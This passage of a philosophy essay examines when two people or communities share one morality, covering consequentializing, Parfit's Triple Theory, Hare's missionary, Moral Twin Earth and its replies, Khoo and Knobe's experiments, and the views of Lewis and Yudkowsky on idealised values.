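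If these critics are right, we can't assume that every morality can be written as a ranking of outcomes to be maximised. We can still test whether two moralities always give the same verdicts by comparing what Brown calls their rightness functions. A morality's rightness function lists, for each person and each set of options, the options that person may choose. Two moralities are *deontically equivalent* if their rightness functions are the same.

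But even an exact match may not make them the same theory. Brown imagines hiring someone to paint his red house blue, and finding that the painter has instead built a perfect blue replica next door. His own house is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist copy of a religious morality might match all its verdicts and still be a different theory.

Dreier came to believe that such theories are only notational variants, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* reports one of Dreier's examples. A follower of Rawls says that equality helps make an act right but does not make its outcome good. Somebody else says that equality does make the outcome good, and that this helps make the act right. If equality affects their verdicts in exactly the same way, they may soon realise that they disagree only about how to use the word "good".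 Dreier suspects that this is true in general, and that only a moral view's verdicts matter.

Portmore disagrees, because he thinks a moral theory should also explain its verdicts. Schroeder points out that Portmore and Dreier both recommend consequentializing but give incompatible arguments for it. Portmore thinks the consequentialist version of a theory can be more plausible than the original, which is impossible if the two are the same theory.

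Schroeder's own reply to Dreier uses a view that the philosopher Robert Nozick described. On this view, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's happiness against another's. The ban on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Somebody who holds this view has good reason to call only happiness "good", because her morality has two parts that work differently. A single ranking of outcomes could reproduce her verdicts, but it would not show the difference between the two parts.

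People's reasons also affect how they respond to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a believer who thinks that we should do whatever God wants, and that God, being perfectly good, wants us to maximise happiness. She agrees with an ordinary utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, she would have to accept that torturing them was right, and the utilitarian would not. If a cruel God is possible, the two value functions are not formally equivalent, because they give different verdicts in some possible situation. If God is good by necessity, they are equivalent, and the difference shows up only in how each person would respond to a false belief about what God wants.

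A difference in reasons matters more before idealisation than after it. Two neighbours who agree about everything for different reasons may disagree as soon as they learn something new. If they still agree once they have all the facts, no discovery can make them disagree. Their different reasons could still affect what they regret and how they explain the rules to their children, but would no longer affect what they do.

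### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that three rival traditions in ethics agree about which acts are wrong, and he compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Kantians, he thought, should condemn an act if it breaks the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Rule consequentialists condemn it if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, condemn it if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

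Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, explains Parfit's view that what a person can rationally will depends on her reasons. She has reasons to care about herself, about people close to her, and about everyone impartially. She can't use the wrongness of an act as a reason, because the principles are supposed to determine what is wrong. A rule that the whole world accepted from now on would affect vastly more strangers than friends. Parfit therefore thinks her impartial reasons are strong enough for her to rationally will the rules with the best results, even if she and her family would do better under others. He also thinks these are the only rules everyone could rationally will. If so, the Kantian's principles are the same as the rule consequentialist's.

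Bringing in the contractualists requires a bigger change. Scanlon allowed people to reject a principle only on the basis of its effects on a single individual, which stops many small benefits from adding up to outweigh one person's serious loss. Parfit removed this restriction. Many contractualists adopted the theory because it rules out adding up benefits in this way, so Parfit's argument shows at most that they would agree with consequentialists if they gave up the restriction.

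Hooker thinks the agreement should not surprise us. Parfit used reflective equilibrium, so he preferred the version of each theory that best fitted our intuitions about particular acts. Theories that fit the same intuitions tend to give the same verdicts. Hooker adds that Parfit should have included common-sense morality, which has much the same rules but takes no position on whether a single principle lies behind them. Including it would make a Quadruple Theory, and adding the best version of virtue ethics might make a Quintuple Theory.

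This explanation makes Parfit's result much weaker evidence that people converge, because we should expect three theories to agree if they were all revised to fit the same moral judgements.

Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it is unclear whether it leaves us with three theories or one. If there are three, they agree about every act but give conflicting explanations. The Kantian says that an act is wrong because it breaks principles that everyone could will, and the rule consequentialist says that it is wrong because it breaks rules that would have the best results. Since they agree about every act, they can no longer use examples to decide between these explanations. This is awkward for Parfit, who feared that deep disagreement threatened the idea that there are moral truths.

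Parfit also offered a single Triple Theory, on which an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by a principle that passes all three tests. He called this view one-third consequentialist, because it includes consequentialists' claims about which principles we ought to follow but not their claims about why. A consequentialist who accepts it therefore gives up her explanation of why we ought to follow these principles, which is what made her a consequentialist. We could say instead that each tradition has found one of three reasons why the act is wrong, just as a train ticket might be invalid both because it is forged and because it is out of date. But most Kantians and consequentialists would then have to give up their belief that their own explanation is complete.

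Whether Parfit's climbers have one morality depends on what we want to compare. They have the same one if a morality is a code of conduct, because they would forbid the same acts and teach the same rules, but they have three if a morality also includes an account of what makes acts wrong. The first way of counting seems better for most of the purposes discussed so far. A Kantian and a rule consequentialist who agreed about every possible act would never need to bargain over what to do, and it would be odd to say they live by different moralities.

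### Is formal equivalence necessary or sufficient?

Two people can share a morality in the ordinary sense even if their value functions are not formally equivalent. If one rescue captain would risk the five certain lives for a 60 per cent chance of saving all ten, and another would wait for 61 per cent, their value functions are not formally equivalent. The two sisters who gave slightly different weight to family loyalty would also fail the test, as would most people if we compared them with themselves a year earlier. To decide how far two functions can depart from equivalence and still count as one morality, we need a different kind of measure, one of the distance between them.

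Giving the same verdicts comes closer to being sufficient. If two people would permit the same acts in every possible situation, including gambles and each other's positions, they follow the same code. But they may not be talking about the same thing. If Jane and Eric agreed about every act, each would still be reporting only their own attitudes. Similarly, a Kantian and a rule consequentialist might agree about which acts are wrong but use "wrong" for different properties.

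Still, such complete agreement would need explaining. There are infinitely many possible choices, and two people answering unrelated questions would be very unlikely to agree on all of them. Unless they had influenced each other, or somebody had adjusted their theories to fit the same intuitions, they would probably agree for the same reason as the two surveyors, who had measured the same mountain.

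## When two communities mean the same thing by "right"

When two communities call different acts right, it can be hard to tell whether they mean the same thing by "right", in which case at least one of them is mistaken, or different things, in which case both may be correct. Philosophers have mostly studied the question by imagining meetings between peoples who seem to share a moral vocabulary but apply it to different things.

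### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they too use the word "good" to praise people. The missionary uses it for people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders use it for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The islanders can tell that he is praising people, and are only surprised that he praises such unlikely ones. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) retell the story in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, but disown the stereotype behind it.

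Hare concluded that "good" means the same to the missionary and the islanders, and that its main meaning lies in its use to commend things. If its meaning depended on the sort of people each side applies it to, the missionary's word would partly mean "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something about scalps. The missionary could then say that a famous scalp collector was not good, the islanders could say that he was, and both statements could be true. Hare thought it obvious that the two sides would be disagreeing.

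A. J. Ayer, who treated moral judgments as expressions of feeling, did not draw this conclusion. He considered one man who calls thrift a virtue and another who calls it a vice. If each is only saying whether he approves of thrift, both may be right. Ayer accepted that the two men are not really disputing, and that nobody ever disputes about questions of value.

If Hare is right, the missionary and the islanders will keep meaning the same thing by "good" as long as they use it to commend, however long they reflect. But this does not yet give them a shared subject in the sense that matters here. Commending is something speakers do, and we have not found a property of the scalp collector himself that one side could be mistaken about.

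### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a version of Hare's argument against *naturalist realists*, who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. These realists have to explain how a word like "good" could refer to a natural property that most speakers can't define. Some borrowed the *causal theory of reference*. In the simple version described in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), people first attach a word to something, and each later speaker intends to refer to whatever earlier speakers referred to. This is how people could talk about H₂O for centuries before anyone knew chemistry.

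The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated the theory in 1975 with Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Most people who consider the case think that when people on Twin Earth say "water", they refer to XYZ. If an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and someone there says "water is not H₂O", both are right, and they don't disagree.

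Horgan and Timmons changed the moral practice instead of the water. Suppose that on Earth people's use of "good" responds, in the long run, to whether an act maximises happiness. On Moral Twin Earth people also use "good" to assess acts and institutions and to reason about well-being. They normally try to do what they call good, and they give it special weight in deciding what to do. But their use of the word responds to whether everyone could will the act as a universal law. According to the causal theory, the two words refer to different properties, so if an Earthling says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin says it is not, each may be speaking truly in her own language.

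Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree. They conclude that moral words don't work like "water" and that the causal theory is wrong about them. They also claim that they can construct a planet that raises the same problem for any other naturalist theory of reference a realist proposes.

As the story stands, the people on one planet may simply be ignorant or confused. The harder case, which bears on idealised values, is one where people on both planets have learned all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error for as long as we like, but those on Earth still aim at happiness and those on its twin at universal laws. Whether they share a subject then depends on what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another.

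### Causal regulation

Richard Boyd, whose theory was the original target, may have an answer. Väyrynen points out in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that, on Boyd's theory, a word doesn't refer to a property just because the property influences its use. The causal links between them must also tend, over time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of that property. So if a community's word "good" refers to goodness, at least some of its members must be fairly reliable at finding out about goodness when bias doesn't interfere.

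Suppose the two planets' views would converge as they reflected. Boyd can then say that their words referred to the same property from the start and that they had rival theories of it. He says something similar about Newtonians, who talked about mass and energy while being badly wrong about space and time. Now suppose the planets' views would still differ even without bias. Realism implies that at most one planet is approaching the truth about goodness, so the other must have begun with worse beliefs, used less reliable methods, or given the word a different role. Väyrynen argues that when we spell out any of these possibilities, it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing. The twins may be reasoning very well about some other property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

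On this account, people on the two idealised planets would be studying different things, and neither group would have to be mistaken. Boyd allows, though, that "good" might refer partly to each of two properties, if two communities developed incommensurable ways for people to flourish. Still, it is awkward that neither planet's people could find out which of them were studying goodness. Each group would think that it was, and that the other was studying quoodness.

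Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, argues against the causal theory with a story that involves no disagreement. You wake up after a spaceship crash and tell an alien nurse that it would be wrong to push the man in the trolley problem. She explains that you might have come from either of two planets, where different properties regulate people's moral concepts, and that the crash may have scrambled your moral judgment. Investigators then discover that you come from the planet where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts and everyone thinks the man should be pushed. Most of us would not take this discovery to settle that pushing him is right. But if you had forgotten your chemistry and learned that the stuff called "water" on your home planet was XYZ, you would accept that water is XYZ.

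In a second story, racist and sexist politicians start winning elections. You wonder whether hierarchies of race, class and gender might turn out to be the strongest influences on how people use "right" across all of history, with recent concern for everyone's happiness only a temporary exception. Even if that were so, it would not make the hierarchies right. A defender of Boyd could reply that prejudice distorts moral judgment and so does not help determine what "right" refers to. But the defender then needs a way to distinguish distortion from learning, which was the difficulty with the stockbroker in the monastery.

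### A mature folk theory

The philosopher Frank Jackson starts from what people already believe about morality. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, explain his approach by comparing moral words with words for mental states. We gather the opinions and habits of ordinary moral thinking, including which acts people call obligatory, how obligation bears on blame, and how much weight it has in decisions. This folk theory matures as people refine it. "Obligatory" refers to whatever property best fits the role that the mature theory gives the word, provided the fit is good enough. Since the fit need not be perfect, a community may be wrong about some of what it calls obligatory.

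If the mature theories of our two planets were similar, one property might best fit both, and the planets would be talking about the same thing despite their differences. If the theories were less similar, each might fit a different property. But if they differed too much, it would no longer seem to us that the planets disagreed. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that doing obligatory acts regularly helps people lose fat and gain muscle. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness, much as Davidson thought that people with enough false beliefs about "trees" probably don't mean trees. Horgan and Timmons need two theories that are different enough to refer to different properties but similar enough that we are still sure the planets disagree, and such a pair may not exist.

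On Jackson's approach, therefore, whether the idealised planets share a subject depends partly on how close their values are. Horgan and Timmons also complain that, on this approach, people with different folk theories could not even understand each other, but this does not follow. Someone who understands how her own theory connects obligation with blame and motive can also understand a theory that connects them differently, just as she can consider revising her own.

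### The role of guiding action

The twins' word seems to be a moral word because of its role in their decisions, so perhaps that role should determine what it refers to. Ralph Wedgwood developed a theory of this kind for "ought" in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). On this theory, a rational woman who judges that she ought to emigrate is committed to planning to emigrate. No particular standard is built into this concept of "ought", so people can share it whatever they think anyone ought to do. People on both planets have the concept, and presumably the missionary and the islanders do too.

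Schroeder (2019) observes in *A Common Subject for Ethics* that we still need to know what the shared concept refers to. If some plans are correct and others are not, regardless of what any planet would favour on reflection, then "ought" can refer to what the correct plans have in common, and at least one of the idealised planets is mistaken. If no plans are correct in this sense, the planets' words play the same role and their plans conflict, but there is nothing for them to be mistaken about.

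### Reference magnets

People have applied the word "water" to a finite number of puddles, rivers and cups. These uses fit the property of being water, but they also fit the property of being water before the year 3000 and gin afterwards. David Lewis influentially proposed that the word refers to water because water is a more natural category, one that marks a real division in the world. Such categories are called *reference magnets* because words tend to refer to them even when usage fits something else as well or slightly better.

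Mark van Roojen applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Dunaway and McPherson developed it in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). They start by noting that "water" would refer to something else if the lakes held different stuff, while "wrong" seems to keep its reference through large changes in how people use it and where they live. If moral wrongness is a powerful magnet, people on both planets may be talking about it even though neither group uses "wrong" quite accurately.

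If a reference magnet fixed the meaning of "right", people on both idealised planets would be talking about the same property, and those on at least one planet would be wrong about it. Their error would be the odd kind Davis described, in which people lack no information and reason without mistakes. This is coherent, but it requires a property that marks a deeper division than its rivals do, and it's hard to see why failing to maximise happiness should be more or less natural than failing a test of universal law. If both properties were equally strong magnets, each planet's word would probably refer to the one that better fits how people there use it.

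*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stability of "wrong" without giving wrongness this special status. Roughly, the right interpretation of people is the one that makes their thoughts and actions most reasonable. If a community uses a word to decide whom to blame, and it is reasonable to blame people only for acting wrongly, we should interpret the word as referring to wrongness. This works for both planets, but it relies on moral assumptions about what is reasonable. The idealised twins could follow the same method with their own assumptions and conclude that both planets' words refer to the property the twins care about. Unless something makes one set of assumptions correct, we will have two interpretations of the same words.

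### The end of inquiry

Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, recommends that realists take meaning to depend on where a community's moral inquiry would end, which makes present usage matter less. On this view, if the two planets would eventually reach the same moral theory, they are already talking about the same subject. Likewise, a slaveholder who would become an abolitionist is already talking about the same thing as the abolitionists, but is wrong about it.

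Merli accepts that if two planets would reach very different moral theories, their words refer to different properties. He asks us to imagine Earth's moral thinkers after they have carefully considered the twins' theory and rejected it in favour of consequentialism. Merli thinks these thinkers would deny that the twins mean the same thing by "right" as they do, and that we should trust these better-informed versions of ourselves over our own sense that the planets disagree.

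It is not clear why they would deny it. Many Kantians have studied utilitarianism closely and rejected it, but they think utilitarians have the wrong theory of right action, not that utilitarians mean something else by "right". Further reflection might make them more confident that utilitarians are mistaken without changing their view of what utilitarians mean.

Merli himself sees a difficulty if the two final theories are similar but not identical, because the idealised thinkers would then presumably regard each other as talking about the same thing. He doubts that two similar theories could both be fully coherent and stable. Many mixtures of consequentialist and other ideas seem to fail under criticism, and a philosopher such as Peter Singer can argue from ordinary convictions to conclusions that most people find bizarre. There may therefore be few theories on which moral inquiry can settle.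 But the utilitarians who disagreed only about which pleasures are best are a counterexample, unless one of their views is unstable. For such cases, Merli suggests that our present word "right" may be ambiguous between two senses that later inquiry would separate, as philosophers now separate what is right given all the facts from what is right given the evidence.

Where to draw the line is also a problem. We can imagine a long series of planets, each with a moral practice only slightly different from the last. If the final theories at the two ends are far enough apart, "right" must stop referring to rightness somewhere in between, although neighbouring planets hardly differ. Merli replies that our intuitions about shared meaning weaken as the planets become stranger. This explains why we can't find the boundary, but it doesn't make the boundary less arbitrary.

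Boyd, Jackson and Merli all let a community's own practice, or an improved version of it, determine what its words refer to. Two idealised communities with very different values are then likely to mean different things by "right". They can mean the same thing only if the reference is fixed by something that neither community's reflection settles, such as a reference magnet or a fact about which plans are correct. Those who doubt that any such thing exists have to accept that some conflicts between idealised communities are mere differences rather than disagreements.

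### Eklund's question

People whose moral words refer to different things may also lack a neutral vocabulary for asking what to do. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers communities in which even the words that guide action most directly, such as "ought", refer to different things. Suppose we ought to give to strangers, while the twins ought* to keep everything for their families, where "ought*" is the twins' word. We give and they don't. Each community acts on its own word, and neither has a false belief.

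A realist will want to add that we are the ones getting it right. We can truly say that people ought to do what they ought to do, but the twins can just as truly say that people ought* to do what they ought* to do. If we ask which of the two concepts we *should* use, "should" is our word, and the twins have their own. Eklund asks whether anything in the world favours one side, and if so, how we could state what it is. He prefers a theory on which two words with the same role in guiding action can't refer to different things, so the situation could never arise. This is close to Wedgwood's view, and defenders of such a theory have to explain what the role makes both words refer to.

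*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises the same issue for a single person. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might learn all the moral truths and all the twin-moral truths. When these support different acts, she still has to decide which to follow, and knowing more about what the words mean will not help. Two idealised communities that understood each other perfectly would be in her position, except that each would already have chosen.

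### Bentham and Thomson

Schroeder believes these imaginary planets distract from an older difficulty, which he calls the Common Subject Problem. Horgan and Timmons ask how two communities could come to refer to one property, whereas Schroeder asks what that property could be. Examples from Earth are enough to show why his question is hard.

Suppose wrongness simply consists in failing to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. This fits how Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged whether something was wrong, since he looked at pleasures and pains. But the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended abortion and self-defence by appealing to rights, and she often paid no attention to consequences. The supposition implies that she spent her career writing about the balance of pleasure and pain while using very bad methods to investigate it, which makes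 poor sense of her work.

People can be badly wrong about the nature of something and still refer to it. Our ancestors thought water was an element, but they were good at finding it, and their mistakes about snow or clear spirits were the kind a generally reliable person makes. Thomson also knew a lot about right and wrong, for example that it is generally wrong to kill innocent people or break promises. She did not learn all of this from others, so her methods can't have been terrible.

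Schroeder distinguishes three responses. *Dividers* conclude that no single property is what everybody means by "wrongness", which is one motive for relativism and expressivism. *Deflaters* think that there isn't much of a problem, and that Thomson could have been talking about Bentham's property all along. A Deflater might say that people form moral beliefs in several ways, and that one of Thomson's, sympathy with others' pleasure and pain, was reliable even if the rest were not. This is a better reply than saying that she inherited her most general moral knowledge from her elders, which would hardly explain how anyone knows that a particular recent war was wrong.

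*Uniters* look for a property that would make sense of everyone's thinking, and Schroeder encourages us to take them seriously. Ideal observer theory is one of his examples. If an act is wrong when a fully informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it, then Bentham and Thomson were both approaching the question sensibly whenever they tried to be informed, rational and impartial. A small mistake about how such an observer would react could lead to a large mistake about what is wrong. This explanation works even for people who don't accept the theory or have never heard of it.

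Uniting is the most promising response for disagreements between actual people, because it explains how they could be talking about the same subject and still disagree so much. It is less helpful for the idealised planets, because it traces moral disagreement to shortfalls in information, rationality or impartiality, and their inhabitants have no such shortfalls. If the inhabitants met every condition on Firth's list and still reacted differently to an act, his theory would imply that the act is neither right nor wrong, so both planets would be mistaken about the subject they share.

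Schroeder also objects to Horgan and Timmons's claim that they can find a counterexample to every naturalist theory of reference. To construct one, they have to know which features of a practice make us think that two words mean the same. If the important feature is the word's role in motivating people, a naturalist can include that role in her theory, since motivation is natural too. This seems right, but including that role doesn't tell us which property the word refers to, so we would still have to solve Schroeder's own problem.

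### Is it clear that the planets disagree?

Janice Dowell (2016) questions whether our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are evidence of anything. In Putnam's case, we apply our own word "water", which we know how to use. In Horgan and Timmons's case, we have to judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as ours, and being a competent speaker of English does not make anyone good at that. If she is right, we can't use the intuition to show that the idealised planets share a subject, but its unreliability doesn't show that their subjects differ either. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's earlier attempt to explain it away. Sinhababu's story about the nurse avoids Dowell's doubt, because we only have to judge whether pushing the man would be right.

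In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested what ordinary speakers think. In their largest experiment, 521 people read about a man named Dylan who tried out a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim says that he did. Sam belonged to Jim's culture, a tribe in the Amazon or a species from another planet. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7. Some rated whether Jim and Sam disagree, and the others rated whether at least one of them must be incorrect.

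The average rating for disagreement was about 6.0 when Sam shared Jim's culture, and 5.8 when Sam was an Amazonian or an extraterrestrial. The rating for whether at least one of them must be incorrect fell from 5.4 for the same culture to 4.7 for the Amazonian and 4.2 for the extraterrestrial. In an earlier experiment, 248 people judged whether it was appropriate for Jim to answer "No". The pattern was similar, although only the difference for extraterrestrials was statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 299 people, an extraterrestrial sometimes claimed instead that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. Participants thought that it was appropriate to reject this claim (5.6) and that someone must be incorrect (5.2). For the stabbing, the two ratings were 5.1 and 3.7.

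Khoo and Knobe conclude that people can disagree about morality even when neither has to be incorrect, so a theory of moral language should allow for this. Their results make it hard to infer directly from disagreement, as Hare did, that two communities mean the same thing. The results are weaker evidence that distant communities are talking about different things. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the ratings for extraterrestrials suggest that people were divided or unsure. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth also resemble us much more than an alien species would. The Amazonian may be a better comparison, and in that case the average participant leaned towards thinking that somebody was incorrect.

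### Disagreement without a shared subject

People can disagree without making incompatible claims. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and the other says "No, let's get a beer", neither has said anything true or false. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in attitude, like the one between the two diners. Allan Gibbard develops the idea in terms of plans. For him, to call an act the thing to do is, roughly, to plan to do it if one is ever in that situation, and two people disagree if nobody could coherently adopt both of their plans.

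On Gibbard's view, the idealised planets disagree regardless of what their words refer to. Each can call the other mistaken, because saying so is a way of rejecting the other's plan. But this isn't the kind of mistake that gave the woman with the wise stranger a reason to doubt her own values. If both the twins' plans and ours would survive any amount of reflection, "they are mistaken" expresses our opposition to what they do without identifying anything they have missed.

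Plunkett and Sundell agree that disagreement is a conflict between attitudes, which may be beliefs, desires or plans. They add that people often express such a conflict by using a word in different ways. Suppose a city will subsidise only "affordable" housing. Two councillors agree about a new flat's rent and what local people earn, but one says the flat is affordable and the other says it isn't. They may mean different things by the word, so that both statements are true, but they still disagree about how the council ought to use it. Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Each councillor argues for the usage she favours by using the word that way, without discussing the word itself.

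The missionary and the islanders might be negotiating in this way. Their societies use "good" to decide whom to admire and imitate, so a dispute about how to use the word is also a dispute about how to live. This is a plausible account of many moral arguments, including those about what counts as torture or consent. It works less well for "ought", because asking how people ought to use "ought" raises Eklund's problem again.

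Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, uses the idea of metalinguistic negotiation to help relativists out of a dilemma. Relativists often cite moral disputes between distant communities as evidence for their view. If these are real disagreements and disagreement always means that someone is mistaken, the communities' moral systems are not on a par. If they aren't real disagreements, the systems don't seem to conflict. Sodoma also wants to explain why such disputes can give us a reason to reconsider our views. Two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers should both check the sum, but someone who likes liquorice doesn't have to reconsider because a friend dislikes it. If people are negotiating over moral vocabulary, they can discover that the other side's way of thinking is better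 than their own, even if everything they said in their own terms was true.

This gives communities that are still reflecting a good reason to keep talking. Idealised communities have already considered each other's vocabulary. If each still prefers its own, they can bargain over which to use for joint decisions, but neither expects to learn that it has been using the wrong one.

Elliott and Isserow offer another explanation, on which the disputants' beliefs conflict even if their words don't. In their example, which borrows characters from the video game *Mortal Kombat*, Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is obligatory. Kano, from a world with a different folk theory, says it isn't. Their words may refer to different properties, and both may be speaking truly. But Sonya probably also believes that people have weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity. Kano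 thinks they don't, because obligations in his sense provide the weightiest reasons of that kind and none of them requires giving. So they disagree about what people have reason to do, although neither has said so.

In a simpler example, Kano says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. But in his language, "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, since his view permits torturing conscious beings who can speak and hers forbids it.

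This is a good account of why two actual communities would rarely be talking past each other completely, but it relies on Sonya and Kano sharing the question of what people ought to do when all their reasons are taken together. If "ought" in this sense refers to the same thing on both idealised planets, they share a subject and at least one planet is mistaken about it. If it doesn't, the planets are in the same position as Eklund's communities.

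Elliott and Isserow think that their explanation extends to that case too. Two communities might have different words for every kind of reason. But if they connect those words with the rest of the world in similar ways and still apply them to different acts, their theories will probably conflict over some ordinary fact, perhaps about what moves people or how a virtuous person tends to behave. That is likely enough when communities have incomplete knowledge, but people on the idealised planets know all the non-moral facts, so they can't have conflicting beliefs about them. On Gibbard's account, their conflicting plans would still be enough for them to disagree, but neither side would have anything left to learn from the other.

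## Whether two people share one underlying moral question

Perhaps when people call something right or valuable, each person is talking about what he or she would favour after idealisation. If so, two people are talking about the same thing only to the extent that their idealised values match, and defenders of this view must say whose values have to match and how closely. David Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky both defended versions of the view.

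### What we would want to want

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis holds that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To complete the definition, he had to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

Lewis answered that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't desires it without valuing it. A person can also value something without desiring it, as when she feels nothing for a lonely neighbour but wishes she cared about the neighbour's happiness. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person can vividly picture what the thing would be like. A man who has never had a close friend may see no point in friendship, but he is wrong about its value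 if he would want to want it once he could imagine it properly. Lewis called his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denied that it makes every opinion about value true.

According to Nolan, who "we" are may depend on how widely people share these dispositions. If everybody who could fully imagine friendship would want to want it, friendship is a value for all of us. If people would respond differently from one another, the group shrinks, and in the extreme case someone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself.

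If "we" must include all of humanity, a single hermit who could imagine friendship perfectly and still not want to want it would prevent friendship from being a value for anyone. If "we" can mean a smaller group, the hermit can be right that friendship is worthless and his neighbour right that it is valuable, because they are not answering the same question. Neither can tell in advance how large the group is, because neither has reached the ideal conditions, so someone who says that we value friendship doesn't know whom "we" includes.

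Even people who would be disposed alike might not share a morality. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith notes that Lewis analyses value in general, and that a theory of rightness would have to build on that analysis. Lewis also believed that values conflict so badly that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. Two people who value all the same things may therefore act differently when those values conflict. They may also want incompatible outcomes. In letters from 1991 that Nolan discusses, Lewis distinguished trying to be courageous oneself from trying to make courage common. Two soldiers who each want to be the brave one may be disposed alike, just as Ann and Beth had the same rule about cake, yet they want different people to be the brave one.

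Lewis also worried that his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently.

### A morality its owner cannot read

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) fixes what the word "right" refers to. We can use "sexy" so that whether someone is sexy depends on who is looking, or we can use it for whatever suits one particular admirer's taste, whoever is looking. Yudkowsky treats "right" in the second way. When he asks whether an act is right, he is asking whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other such questions. If a pill made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but on this view it would still be wrong, because the answers to those questions would be the same.

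Yudkowsky compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. Imagine people who have never learned to count, but whose brains automatically sort groups of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five. To them, 17 plates and 2 plates look alike. The remainder isn't an extra physical property of the plates, but anyone who sorted 17 plates with 3 would be wrong. Similarly, he thinks an act can really be right even though rightness is something minds compute, not a physical property of the act.

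Nobody could write down the whole computation, because it is enormous and mostly hidden from the person who uses it. It includes the arguments that would change his mind and the standards by which he would accept or reject them. Suppose a man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that we should trust our intuitions. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule that we should obey our intuitions, and offers the ordinary argument that such a marriage harms nobody if both partners consent. If the man would find that argument convincing on reflection, then his own morality already permits the marriage, and his present values only approximate that morality.

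To share a morality, two people need to care about the same things and be open to the same arguments. Scholars who rely on reflective equilibrium and a religious order that relies on prayer might both care about honesty and kindness, but their moralities could develop differently because they disagree about what should change a person's mind.

### Bob and Sally

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this account leaves no room for moral disagreement. When Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they clearly disagree. But if Bob's claim is true whenever his morality prohibits abortion, and everyone accepts that it does, then Sally has no grounds for denying his claim.

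In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that Bob may be wrong about what his own morality prohibits. He compares a morality to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. One such machine, with six states and two symbols, has only twelve entries in its table but writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Someone could read the whole table and still have no idea what the machine would do. Bob's morality is a compact specification like the table, and his fully considered verdict on abortion is part of the output.

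Bob could make several kinds of mistake about that output. He might believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world when they are not. He might have defined a person in terms of the beginning of life, a definition he would give up if he understood consciousness better. His Christian upbringing might still affect how he weighs the considerations, even though he now regards its influence as illegitimate. Or he might have adopted rules because he thinks God's word determines what is right, and would drop them if he lost that belief. Correcting the mistake about awareness would change only his view of the facts and the instrumental values that depend on it, but correcting his definition of a person would change what he says he values for its own sake.

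This shows how Bob can be mistaken, but it does not explain how Sally can disagree with him. Yudkowsky accepts that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them can be wrong about it. He thinks it unrealistic to interpret Sally as making a claim about Bob's morality, so he imagines how the two might describe their dispute if they were unusually sophisticated.

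Sally asks whether Bob thinks most humans ought to be open to persuasion about abortion, and he does. She believes that abortion is right, and that most people would come to agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments. They conclude that they share a moral frame of reference and have reached different answers within it. But Sally admits that they might be wrong, since neither can inspect or fully unfold their own morality. Bob replies that their moralities need not be identical, as long as the meanings match "up to the third decimal place", or are similar enough in the relevant respects to give similar answers about abortion. They agree to treat abortion as one question until someone proves otherwise. If their moralities turned out to differ on the issue, they would have been wrong to think that they disagreed.

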